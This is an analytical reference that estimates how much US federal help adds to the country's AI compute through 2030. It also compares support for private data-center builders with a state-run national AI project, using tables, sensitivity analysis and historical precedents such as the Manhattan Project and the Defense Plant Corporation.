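So far, the US government has helped data centers mostly through publicity, land, loans for power and faster permits, and hardly at all through guaranteed orders for scarce equipment. There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI compute this help has added, so the figures below are this reference's own. In the middle case, federal help accounts for about 1% of US AI compute at the end of both 2028 and 2030, with a range from almost nothing to about 7%.

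### The method

For each project, the added compute on a given date is the compute we would expect with help minus the compute we would expect without it:

**Added compute = (1 − d) × the sum over all projects of (p₁ × C₁ − p₀ × C₀)**

p₁ is the chance that a project goes ahead with help, and C₁ is the compute it would then have running on that date. p₀ and C₀ are the same quantities without help. d is the share of the gain that other sites lose because they need the same chips, equipment or workers.

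Government help can make a data center more likely to be built, make it open sooner, or both. Suppose a planned site would hold 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Help might raise its chance of being built from 70% to 80% and move its opening from mid-2029 to mid-2028.

| Date | Expected with help | Expected without help | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2028 | 2.3 million | 0 | 2.3 million |
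| End of 2030 | 2.3 million | 2.0 million | 0.3 million |

Opening earlier adds a lot of compute in 2028, but that gain is gone by 2030, while the better chance of completion adds a small amount that lasts.

When faster permits or grid connections speed up many sites at once, the extra capacity running at any time is the capacity the country adds each year, times the share of it that benefits, times the years saved. If the country adds 15 GW a year and a tenth of it opens three months early, about 0.4 GW more is running at any time.

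### Converting power to chips

Forecasts and permits usually give a data center's power, so estimating its compute requires a conversion from gigawatts. From here on, capacity means only the power for the computers, unless stated otherwise. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for two operating sites and two planned ones.

| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
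|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon), operating | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene, operating | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Shackelford County, planned | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 | 2,590 |
| Milam County, planned | 857 MW | 2,496,000 | 2,910 |

Milam will get newer chips than Abilene, so each megawatt there should supply more than twice as much compute. The estimate uses Abilene's ratio of compute to power for 2026 and Milam's, about 2.9 million per gigawatt, for everything installed from 2027 on.

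The ratio can also be wrong for a site that is already running. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimated compute of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated power barely changed, and the compute estimate fell because Epoch AI had revised its view of which chips were inside. H100-equivalents are also based on the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that actual performance can differ.

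### How much compute the country has

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. New chips take about three months to install, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the chips running at the end of 2026 are roughly those sold by the end of September, or 41 million. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which gives a US total of about 30 million.

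Epoch AI's site records give a similar figure. The 99 sites it tracks have 15.7 GW of power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. If they also have 46% of the power, the world has about 34 GW and the United States about 25 GW. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 25 GW is 31 million H100-equivalents. The figures agree partly by luck, since the 46% could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

Future growth is harder to estimate. The next table compares several ways of doing it.

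| Basis | New US AI capacity per year |
|---|---|
| Pace in 2026, from chip sales | About 15 GW |
| Worldwide spending of $1 trillion a year | 16–19 GW |
| Data centers use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 | About 8 GW |
| Data centers use 15.3% | About 12 GW |
| Data centers use 17% | About 14 GW |

The spending figure comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026. The table assumes that 72% of this goes to the United States, at $38–44 billion per gigawatt. The resulting estimate is probably too high, because some of the money pays for ordinary data centers.

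The 11.8% and 15.3% are the central and highest forecasts in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). The 17% is the highest scenario in *Powering Intelligence 2026* by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. To convert these shares to capacity, the table assumes that the country uses 5,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, that data centers draw 70% of their full power on average, and that AI accounts for three-quarters of their capacity. It also assumes that cooling and other overheads add 30% to the power the computers need, as they do at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

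Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the laboratory's forecast is based on planned shipments of computer equipment, while EPRI's is closer to a map of where developers want to build. Developers' plans tend to be too optimistic, but planned shipments can leave out orders that companies haven't placed yet.

At 15 GW of new capacity a year, the pace of 2026, the United States would have about 117 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and 204 million at the end of 2030. The actual totals could be much higher. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would have about 1.2 billion by the end of 2030, but at Milam's ratio this would take almost 400 GW of new capacity. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, though probably not enough to sustain that growth.

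### The assumptions and the reasons for them

Where a cell gives two chances, the first is with help and the second is without it.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene: chance that the last two buildings (0.21 GW) would otherwise have opened after 2026 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Six later Stargate sites (about 6 GW): time gained | 0 | 1 month | 3 months |
| Portsmouth: first 0.8 GW open by end of 2028 | 35%, 35% | 50%, 35% | 80%, 20% |
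| Portsmouth: first 0.8 GW open by end of 2030 | 70%, 65% | 80%, 65% | 80%, 20% |
| Portsmouth: further capacity open by end of 2030 | 1.4 GW: 25%, 20% | 1.4 GW: 50%, 20% | 3.45 GW: 80%, 20% |
| Loan-financed power: share that needed the loan | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Loan-financed power: share used by AI data centers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Permits and grid rules, 2026: capacity affected and time saved | 0 | 0 | 2%, 3 months |
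| Permits and grid rules, 2028 | 2%, 1 month | 10%, 3 months | 20%, 6 months |
| Permits and grid rules, 2030 | 5%, 1 month | 20%, 4 months | 40%, 6 months |
| Share displaced (d) | 90% | 60% | 30% |

Work in Abilene began before the White House event. Only the last two buildings are due to open close enough to the end of 2026 that a small delay could push them into 2027, and they would have been open by 2028 anyway.

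**Later Stargate sites.** The national site contest may have helped OpenAI find these sites a little sooner. If their capacity comes online evenly over 2027 and 2028, each month gained adds 0.25 GW at the end of 2028. More of the capacity will probably come online near the end of that period, so each month gained would add more. By the end of 2030, the contest adds nothing because these sites would have opened by then without it.

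**Portsmouth.** The first phase can run mostly on existing grid equipment, so it depends less on Japanese money and federal land than the rest of the campus. The low and middle cases include a further 1.4 GW, the amount the first planned gas plant could supply. The developer wants to start building the plant in early 2027 and begin operating it in the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). A 50% chance of operation by the end of 2030 allows for long delays. In July 2026, Ohio's environmental agency found that a water-quality application for the project was incomplete.

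The 20% chance without help is slightly below the share in EPRI's most cautious scenario, in which a quarter of projects in advanced planning are running by 2030 (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). The high case assumes that Nvidia's 2030 schedule for the first 4.25 GW is realistic and that few of those buildings would have opened without federal help.

**Loan-financed power.** Southern's new gas plants, Alliant's projects and the Crane reactor total about 8 GW. The estimate assumes that 2 GW is running by the end of 2028 and all of it by the end of 2030. It excludes Palisades because that loan closed in 2024. Southern would probably have built its plants anyway, so the middle case credits the loans with only a tenth of the power. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more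 compute for leading AI developers, which supports a low figure.

The Department of Energy credits the Southern loan with adding more than 16 GW. If all of that were new and went to AI data centers, it would support about 36 million H100-equivalents, 17 times the middle estimate for all kinds of government help in 2030.

**Permits and grid rules.** Most campuses on private land need no major federal permit. For those waiting for a grid connection, an exemption from review usually saves at most six months. The effect grows by 2030 because the December 2026 permitting law and interruptible grid connections will have had time to work. No data set shows how many sites will benefit, so the estimates in these rows are little better than informed guesses.

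**Displacement.** If the world's chip supply were fixed, every chip in a government-helped campus would otherwise have gone to another buyer. About 72% of those chips would have gone to other American sites, so the United States would keep 28% of the gain and the world would gain nothing. The middle case uses 60% because chip production has some time to respond. The low case assumes that helped campuses also take turbines and electricians from other American sites. The high case assumes that power is the main limit and that any site with power can get chips.

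### The result

Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases. The first six rows are in gigawatts, before displacement.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Later Stargate sites | 0 | 0 / 0.25 / 0.75 | 0 |
| Portsmouth | 0 | 0 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.11 / 0.54 / 2.55 |
| Loan-financed power | 0 | 0 / 0.08 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.31 / 1.38 |
| Permits and grid rules | 0 / 0 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.38 / 1.50 | 0.06 / 1.00 / 3.00 |
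| Total | 0 / 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.83 / 3.08 | 0.17 / 1.85 / 6.93 |
| Added H100-equivalents after displacement, millions | 0 / 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 1.0 / 6.3 | 0.05 / 2.1 / 14 |
| Share of US AI compute | 0 / 0.03% / 0.5% | 0.01% / 0.8% / 5% | 0.02% / 1.1% / 7% |

Almost none of the country's AI compute at the end of 2026 exists because of federal help given since January 2025. A large campus takes more than two years to build, and most of the help is less than 18 months old.

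The gain for 2030 is also small when measured in time. In the baseline, the country adds about 43 million H100-equivalents a year, so an extra 2.1 million means it reaches a given total about two and a half weeks sooner. In the high case, it gets there about four months sooner.

The table leaves out tax relief. If the immediate write-off raises chip purchases by 0.6%, the earlier rough guess, it would add about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, about half as much as all the help counted in the middle case. The effect would be this large because almost every profitable buyer benefits from the write-off, even though it does little for any one campus.

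The table also leaves out federal policies that slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan would cost a data center's owner almost three times what the write-off is worth, if buyers paid 60% of the tariff. Counting the canceled loan guarantee for the Grain Belt power line would also lower the total. The net effect of federal policy could therefore be smaller than the table shows, or even negative.

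### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The middle result for the end of 2030 is 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Assumption changed | With the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement (90% or 30%) | 0.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Permits and grid rules | 1.1 million | 4.5 million |
| Chips per gigawatt (Abilene's ratio or twice Milam's) | 0.9 million | 4.3 million |
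| Portsmouth | 1.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Loan-financed power | 1.8 million | 3.4 million |

Displacement has the largest proportional effect on the estimate, with the high result seven times the low one. It also applies to every project, so better evidence about a single site can't make up for uncertainty about displacement. If chips stay scarce until 2030, even a very successful permitting program will add little compute.

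The number of chips per gigawatt changes the amount of added compute but hardly affects its share of the US total, which stays between 0.9% and 1.1%. Better chips would raise compute both at sites that got government help and at sites that didn't.

### How this compares with published work

The closest published work is the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which estimates what policies are worth to the owner of a 100-megawatt data center. It doesn't estimate how many more data centers companies would build.

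| Change for a 100-megawatt US data center | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Opening one year later | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months later | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Losing the immediate federal write-off | $61 million |

These results support giving permits and grid connections more weight than cheap finance. They are also close to separate estimates for a one-gigawatt campus. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the model's estimate of the write-off's value is $0.61 billion, compared with $0.73 billion for the campus. Its estimate of the cost of a month's delay is about $0.46 billion, compared with $0.65 billion for a finished campus full of chips. The model's delay estimate is lower partly because companies often install the chips last,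 so less money sits idle during a delay.

But a policy that helps one owner doesn't necessarily increase the country's total compute, because the chips may come from a competitor's site.

A January 2026 export rule could let Nvidia and AMD sell up to one million chips to China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Most would be Nvidia H200s, each about equal to one H100 in computing speed. The full million would provide as much compute as all the government help in the middle case adds by the end of 2028. Whether those exports reduce US compute depends, like displacement, on how far chipmakers can expand production.

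Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes a fictional scenario in which Europe triples its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. The 15% is the scenario's goal, so it isn't evidence of what policy can achieve. The forecast is more useful on timing. Even if Europe decided to act in 2026, most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031, which fits the small gains before 2030 in the American estimate.

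### Checks that could replace guesses

The middle case is a gain of about 1%, which is too small to detect in national totals because most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have a range of about a factor of two. Better evidence has to come from comparing individual projects.

The simplest comparison is between sites that got special federal help and sites that didn't. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's 2.3 GW site in Wisconsin, Amazon's 1.9 GW site at New Carlisle and Meta's 1.6 GW site in Louisiana will be finished in 2028, the same year as Stargate's 1.75 GW site in New Mexico. These dates don't suggest that Stargate sites are faster, but the companies' finances differ too much for a fair test.

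A fairer test could compare the opening dates of data centers just above and just below the size threshold in the July 2025 permitting order, which covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new load. These sites should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their opening dates could show the order's effect. Researchers would have to check whether developers had enlarged their plans to qualify. They would also need to collect state permits, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out American sites below about 100 megawatts.

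Researchers could estimate the effect of the interruptible service that federal regulators approved for the Southwest Power Pool in June 2026 by comparing how waits for power change there and in neighboring regions. If the average wait fell from 36 months to 24 in the Southwest Power Pool and from 36 to 33 in neighboring regions, they would attribute nine of the 12 months saved to the service. This would overstate the national gain if developers had moved projects into the region from elsewhere, so researchers would also have to count the projects that left neighboring grids.

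PJM's purchase of new power supply, planned for March 2027, could provide the strongest evidence. PJM will rank the offers and choose some, much as the Energy Department did with grants for small companies. Researchers could compare power plants that barely won a 15-year contract with plants that barely lost. If most of the losing plants were still built on time, the contracts added little. There may be too few bidders for a precise answer, and the results won't be known until the early 2030s.

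Government help varies more between countries than within one, but comparing countries makes it harder to separate the effect of that help from other differences. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning, and the gaps could come from differences in grids, land or companies as well as government help. The European Union's program for very large AI data centers had attracted 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later no construction had begun.

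Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. France has identified sites that are ready for large data centers, so researchers could compare them with French sites that developers found themselves. But the government probably chose places that already had good power connections. To isolate the effect of its help, researchers would need to compare its sites with others that had similar grid capacity before the program began.

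## Helping private builders compared with a state-run project

In the middle estimate, federal help adds about 1% to the country's AI compute by the end of 2030. How much sooner that brings advanced AI depends on how fast compute is growing anyway. The same calculation can show what the government might gain by running a project itself.

### From extra compute to time

If compute grows by a factor of G each year, a country that has C today will have C × G^t after t years. Suppose government help raises the amount by a share x, and compute then keeps growing at the same rate. The country reaches every later level sooner by:

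**Years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(G)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At threefold growth, 10% more compute is worth about one month.

Training compute for leading models still grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while total compute grew only 2.6-fold in the past year. The last column of the table uses 1.25-fold annual growth, roughly the US rate in 2030 if the country keeps adding 15 GW a year.

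| Extra compute | Time gained at 5× a year | At 2.6× a year | At 1.25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (middle estimate for 2030) | 2–3 days | 4 days | 2.5 weeks |
| 7% (high estimate for 2030) | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 9 months | 3 years |

Extra compute saves a country more time when compute is growing slowly, because the country would otherwise wait longer for it. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Leading developers' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. That share can't keep rising forever, and Epoch AI expects their compute growth to depend more directly on total chip production within a few years.

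Help that raises the growth rate of compute is worth much more than a one-time addition. Suppose a milestone is four years away if compute grows 2.6-fold a year. A one-time addition of 10% more compute would bring it forward by five weeks, but raising growth to 2.86-fold a year would bring it forward by more than four months. Most federal help so far speeds up particular sites, so it works like a one-time addition. New memory and turbine factories could raise the growth rate itself.

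### What timeline models add

AI doesn't necessarily improve as fast as compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the link between the two using "time horizon," the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The research group METR found that time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

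In the model, time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. This gives:

**Growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)**

k measures how much training compute extends the time horizon, and r measures how much experiments improve the algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

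Whitfill and his coauthors then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They project that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The dates are based on data up to 2025, so the size of the delay is more informative than the specific years.

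One test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used the same algorithms throughout. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted but leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown in compute would cause even longer delays.

The formula for time gained still holds in this model if the extra compute is split between training and experiments as before. If it all goes to training and r is 1, the time gained is halved. This matters for a state project built around one enormous training run. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Most of the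 rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

The biggest objection is that Whitfill's model assumes research is limited by compute and not by skilled labor. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model rules out a "software-only singularity," in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. If that happened, a new data center would matter much less.

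METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models AI as doing a growing share of AI research. It assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. In the median result, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Compute still matters because AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Under the model's assumptions, 10% more compute raises research output by 5 to 9%.

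When federal help adds compute may matter more than how much it adds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a leading company to have an AI that it would rather keep than its human programmers. In the group's mid-2026 update, one forecaster put the chance of this happening by January 2030 at 60%, assuming that only technical limits slow progress. If he is right, much of the compute that federal help adds by 2030 will arrive too late to affect that milestone, though it could speed up later progress.

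### Lessons from earlier state projects

President Roosevelt gave final approval for an atomic bomb in December 1942, and the Army tested one 31 months later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the project's cost from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, about 15 times the first estimate. In its peak year, the project cost 0.4% of US GDP.

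Companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Brookings estimates that the project cost $1.89 billion through 1945. About 80% of the money went to plants that made fuel for the bombs, and only about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed them.

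Like the Manhattan Project, a state-run AI project would spend most of its money on buildings and equipment, but its goal would be less clear. Everyone could tell whether the atomic bomb worked, and the government was the only customer. Officials would have no such test for transformative AI, and they would have to decide whether the project should also serve businesses and the public.

The Defense Plant Corporation is a better model for building a lot of capacity quickly. The government created it in August 1940 to pay for factories, which it owned and leased to private companies. By 1945, it had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. These facilities produced 96% of the country's synthetic rubber and 71% of its aircraft and aircraft engines.

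Officials had first tried to get private companies to own the factories. They offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a below-market loan for the full cost of an engine plant, but the company declined because military orders might stop before the plant had paid for itself. A tax write-off covered about $6.5 billion of investment, mostly in small projects. Government ownership removed the companies' risk of being left with a useless factory, while still letting them manage production.

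The corporation often approved projects within 24 hours. It also ordered machine tools before factories needed them and paid 30% in advance, so toolmakers could expand without waiting for customers. These orders accounted for nearly half of the machine tools made in the country from 1941 to 1945. A federal order for transformers could work the same way.

State ownership didn't guarantee speed, though. In 1941, Jesse Jones, who headed the corporation's parent agency, took over negotiations for new aluminum plants from his staff. His deal with Alcoa, the dominant producer, caused months of controversy, and less than 10% of the new capacity was available when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Auditors later criticized the corporation's "excessive disregard of cost" and couldn't determine exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

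Modern government supercomputers have taken longer to build than private data centers. The Department of Energy announced its contract for Frontier, at Oak Ridge, in May 2019, and the machine topped the world ranking in May 2022. El Capitan, in California, took more than five years from contract to first place. Each draws only 20 to 30 megawatts. Part of the wait was because the department had ordered chips that were still in development. Britain bought existing Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI and opened it in July 2025, about 20 months after announcing the full funding, but it has fewer than 6,000 chips.

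The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation and is far larger than any of these. The comparison somewhat favors Abilene, because land clearing comes later in a project than a funding announcement. Still, nothing in the government's recent record suggests that it could build a gigawatt campus faster than private developers.

### What a national AI project could train

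In Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run that a US national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would combine private AI compute and spend between $122 billion and $244 billion a year, matching peak spending on the Manhattan Project or NASA as a share of GDP.

One estimate is that a state-run project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and about 500 times as many as for the largest run at the time. The run would use 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. By that estimate, training would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

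Private companies have since bought chips faster than Berg and Ho projected. As of the end of 2026, the United States has an estimated 30 million H100-equivalents, a year before their project would have had 27 million. These chips are spread across many owners and sites, so a state project would mainly serve to bring them together.

The project's lead over private developers also looks smaller now. The largest run Berg and Ho knew of was for Grok 3, released in early 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from there, private developers will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2028, only a year after the project's deadline. A project that started in January 2027 and took as long as Berg and Ho allowed would finish in mid-2029. It would have better chips by then but would need a much larger run to get ahead.

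Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 GW is probably too low. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW for the computers alone, and even at the ratio planned for Milam County, they would need 9.3 GW. Berg and Ho argued that the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders for power equipment first. That might work, but gas turbines have a five-year wait, so the project would mostly take them from other buyers.

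#### The gain from combining compute

Five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had the most, with 1.7 million. A project that combined all five would have had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Developers' compute has been growing three- to fivefold a year, and at that rate OpenAI would take about 9 to 14 months to reach the combined total. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that combining compute would gain about a year, even without new chips.

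This gain comes only once, and it has drawbacks. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users. A project that took those chips would also cut off the revenue that helps pay for new ones. If the project combined only the research compute, the companies would have little left for their own experiments.

A training run on millions of chips also needs either one enormous site or fast connections between several. The largest site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, a single site will reach 27 million in spring 2029. But Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is expected to have 3.7 million by January 2028, when the trend would require 6 million. Private companies may therefore find it increasingly hard to put enough power in one place, and a government could help most with this problem.

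Getting the chips two years early would not necessarily produce the AI two years early. Berg and Ho point out that developers usually run a series of smaller tests before a much larger training run. A project can run many of these tests at once, but some have to wait for the results of others.

### The two routes compared

The table compares the routes on the assumption that private finance remains available.

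| | Helping private builders | State-run project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More than $800 billion in 2026 from five companies | $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP |
| Time to first operation | 16 months for the first building at Abilene; about 2.1 years for a gigawatt | 20 months to more than five years for recent government supercomputers |
| Chips | Companies compete for them | Government can put its own orders first |
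| Staff | Companies already employ them | Government must hire them or pay their employers |
| Compute for one training run | Largest developer has 28% of the top five's total | Could combine all five |
| Local opposition | Can stop a campus | Federal government can override much of it |
| New president | Finished campuses keep running | Funding may stop |

The five hyperscalers together spend more than six times as much in a year as a new Manhattan Project would, at $122 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hyperscalers compete with each other and spend some of the money on ordinary cloud services. But at $41 billion per gigawatt, the state project would add only about 3 GW a year. OpenAI alone would add almost 4 GW in 2026 if its capacity tripled again, as it did in 2025 to reach 1.9 GW. To get clearly ahead, the government would have to spend much more or take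 over existing compute.

Private spending is also still growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Congress would have to increase a state project's budget at a similar rate to keep pace.

Hiring could be the biggest problem for a state-run project. The Manhattan Project hired about 600,000 people, but most did construction and factory work. An AI project would depend on a much smaller group of researchers and engineers who already earn very high salaries at private companies. The government could hire those companies as contractors, as it hired DuPont for the Manhattan Project. This would let it use their experience, but it would have to persuade rivals to share their methods.

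The case for state ownership is strongest where private companies don't produce enough. *Public Factories* (2026), a law article, describes the long American history of government-owned factories in defense, steel, agriculture and healthcare, and proposes using them again for scarce goods. A public factory for electrical transformers would fit this argument better than a public data center, since private companies already want to build as many data centers as they can power.

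A state project could also build where a county board would refuse a private campus. During the Manhattan Project, the government forced families to leave their land. This authority would save the most time at a site that already has electricity, because elsewhere the project would still have to wait for turbines and power lines.

#### Changes of government and conflicts within it

If Congress approved a gigawatt project in early 2027 and construction began at once, it would probably open in spring 2029, after the next president takes office in January. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, created under President Carter, closed in 1986 partly because the Reagan administration didn't support it. Apollo survived two changes of president before the first Moon landing, but NASA's funding had peaked three years earlier.

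The Defense Plant Corporation had some protection from political risk because it could borrow and reuse its lease income without waiting for Congress each year. A new public company for AI could have similar powers if Congress approved them. Private builders face political risk too, since a new administration can cancel loan commitments or tighten export rules, although a finished campus with paying customers is much harder to stop.

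Even a supportive government can slow a project. In September 2026, for example, federal regulators suspended the power plant auction that the White House had urged the grid operator PJM to hold. A state-run AI project would give officials more ways to delay the work, whether by accident or because they judged the technology too dangerous to keep developing.

### When each route would be faster

As long as private money is plentiful, governments can probably add compute faster by helping private builders than by running their own project. Private builders already have sites, staff and orders for equipment, and a state project would mostly compete with them for the same chips.

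A state project could be faster if the next major advance depended on one very large training run instead of many experiments. Combining existing compute might then bring that advance forward by about a year. The advantage would be greatest if the project began soon and could use data centers that were already running. It would shrink if negotiations with the companies took a year, or if researchers left.

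War could also favor a state-run project, because the government would have stronger reasons to ration electricity and equipment. But Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. The government would then control a larger share of the available chips, though there would be far fewer of them.

A collapse of private finance would change the comparison most, since even the hyperscalers increasingly depend on lenders and investors. If a crash halved the 15 GW of AI capacity that the country adds each year, replacing the lost 7.5 GW would cost about $308 billion a year. A new Manhattan Project with an annual budget of $122 billion could replace about 40% of the loss.

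The money would go further if the government bought half-finished campuses cheaply. It could lease them back to private operators, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with its factories, and keep experienced staff at work. This would probably be faster than starting a new state laboratory or offering loans to companies that were no longer willing to build.
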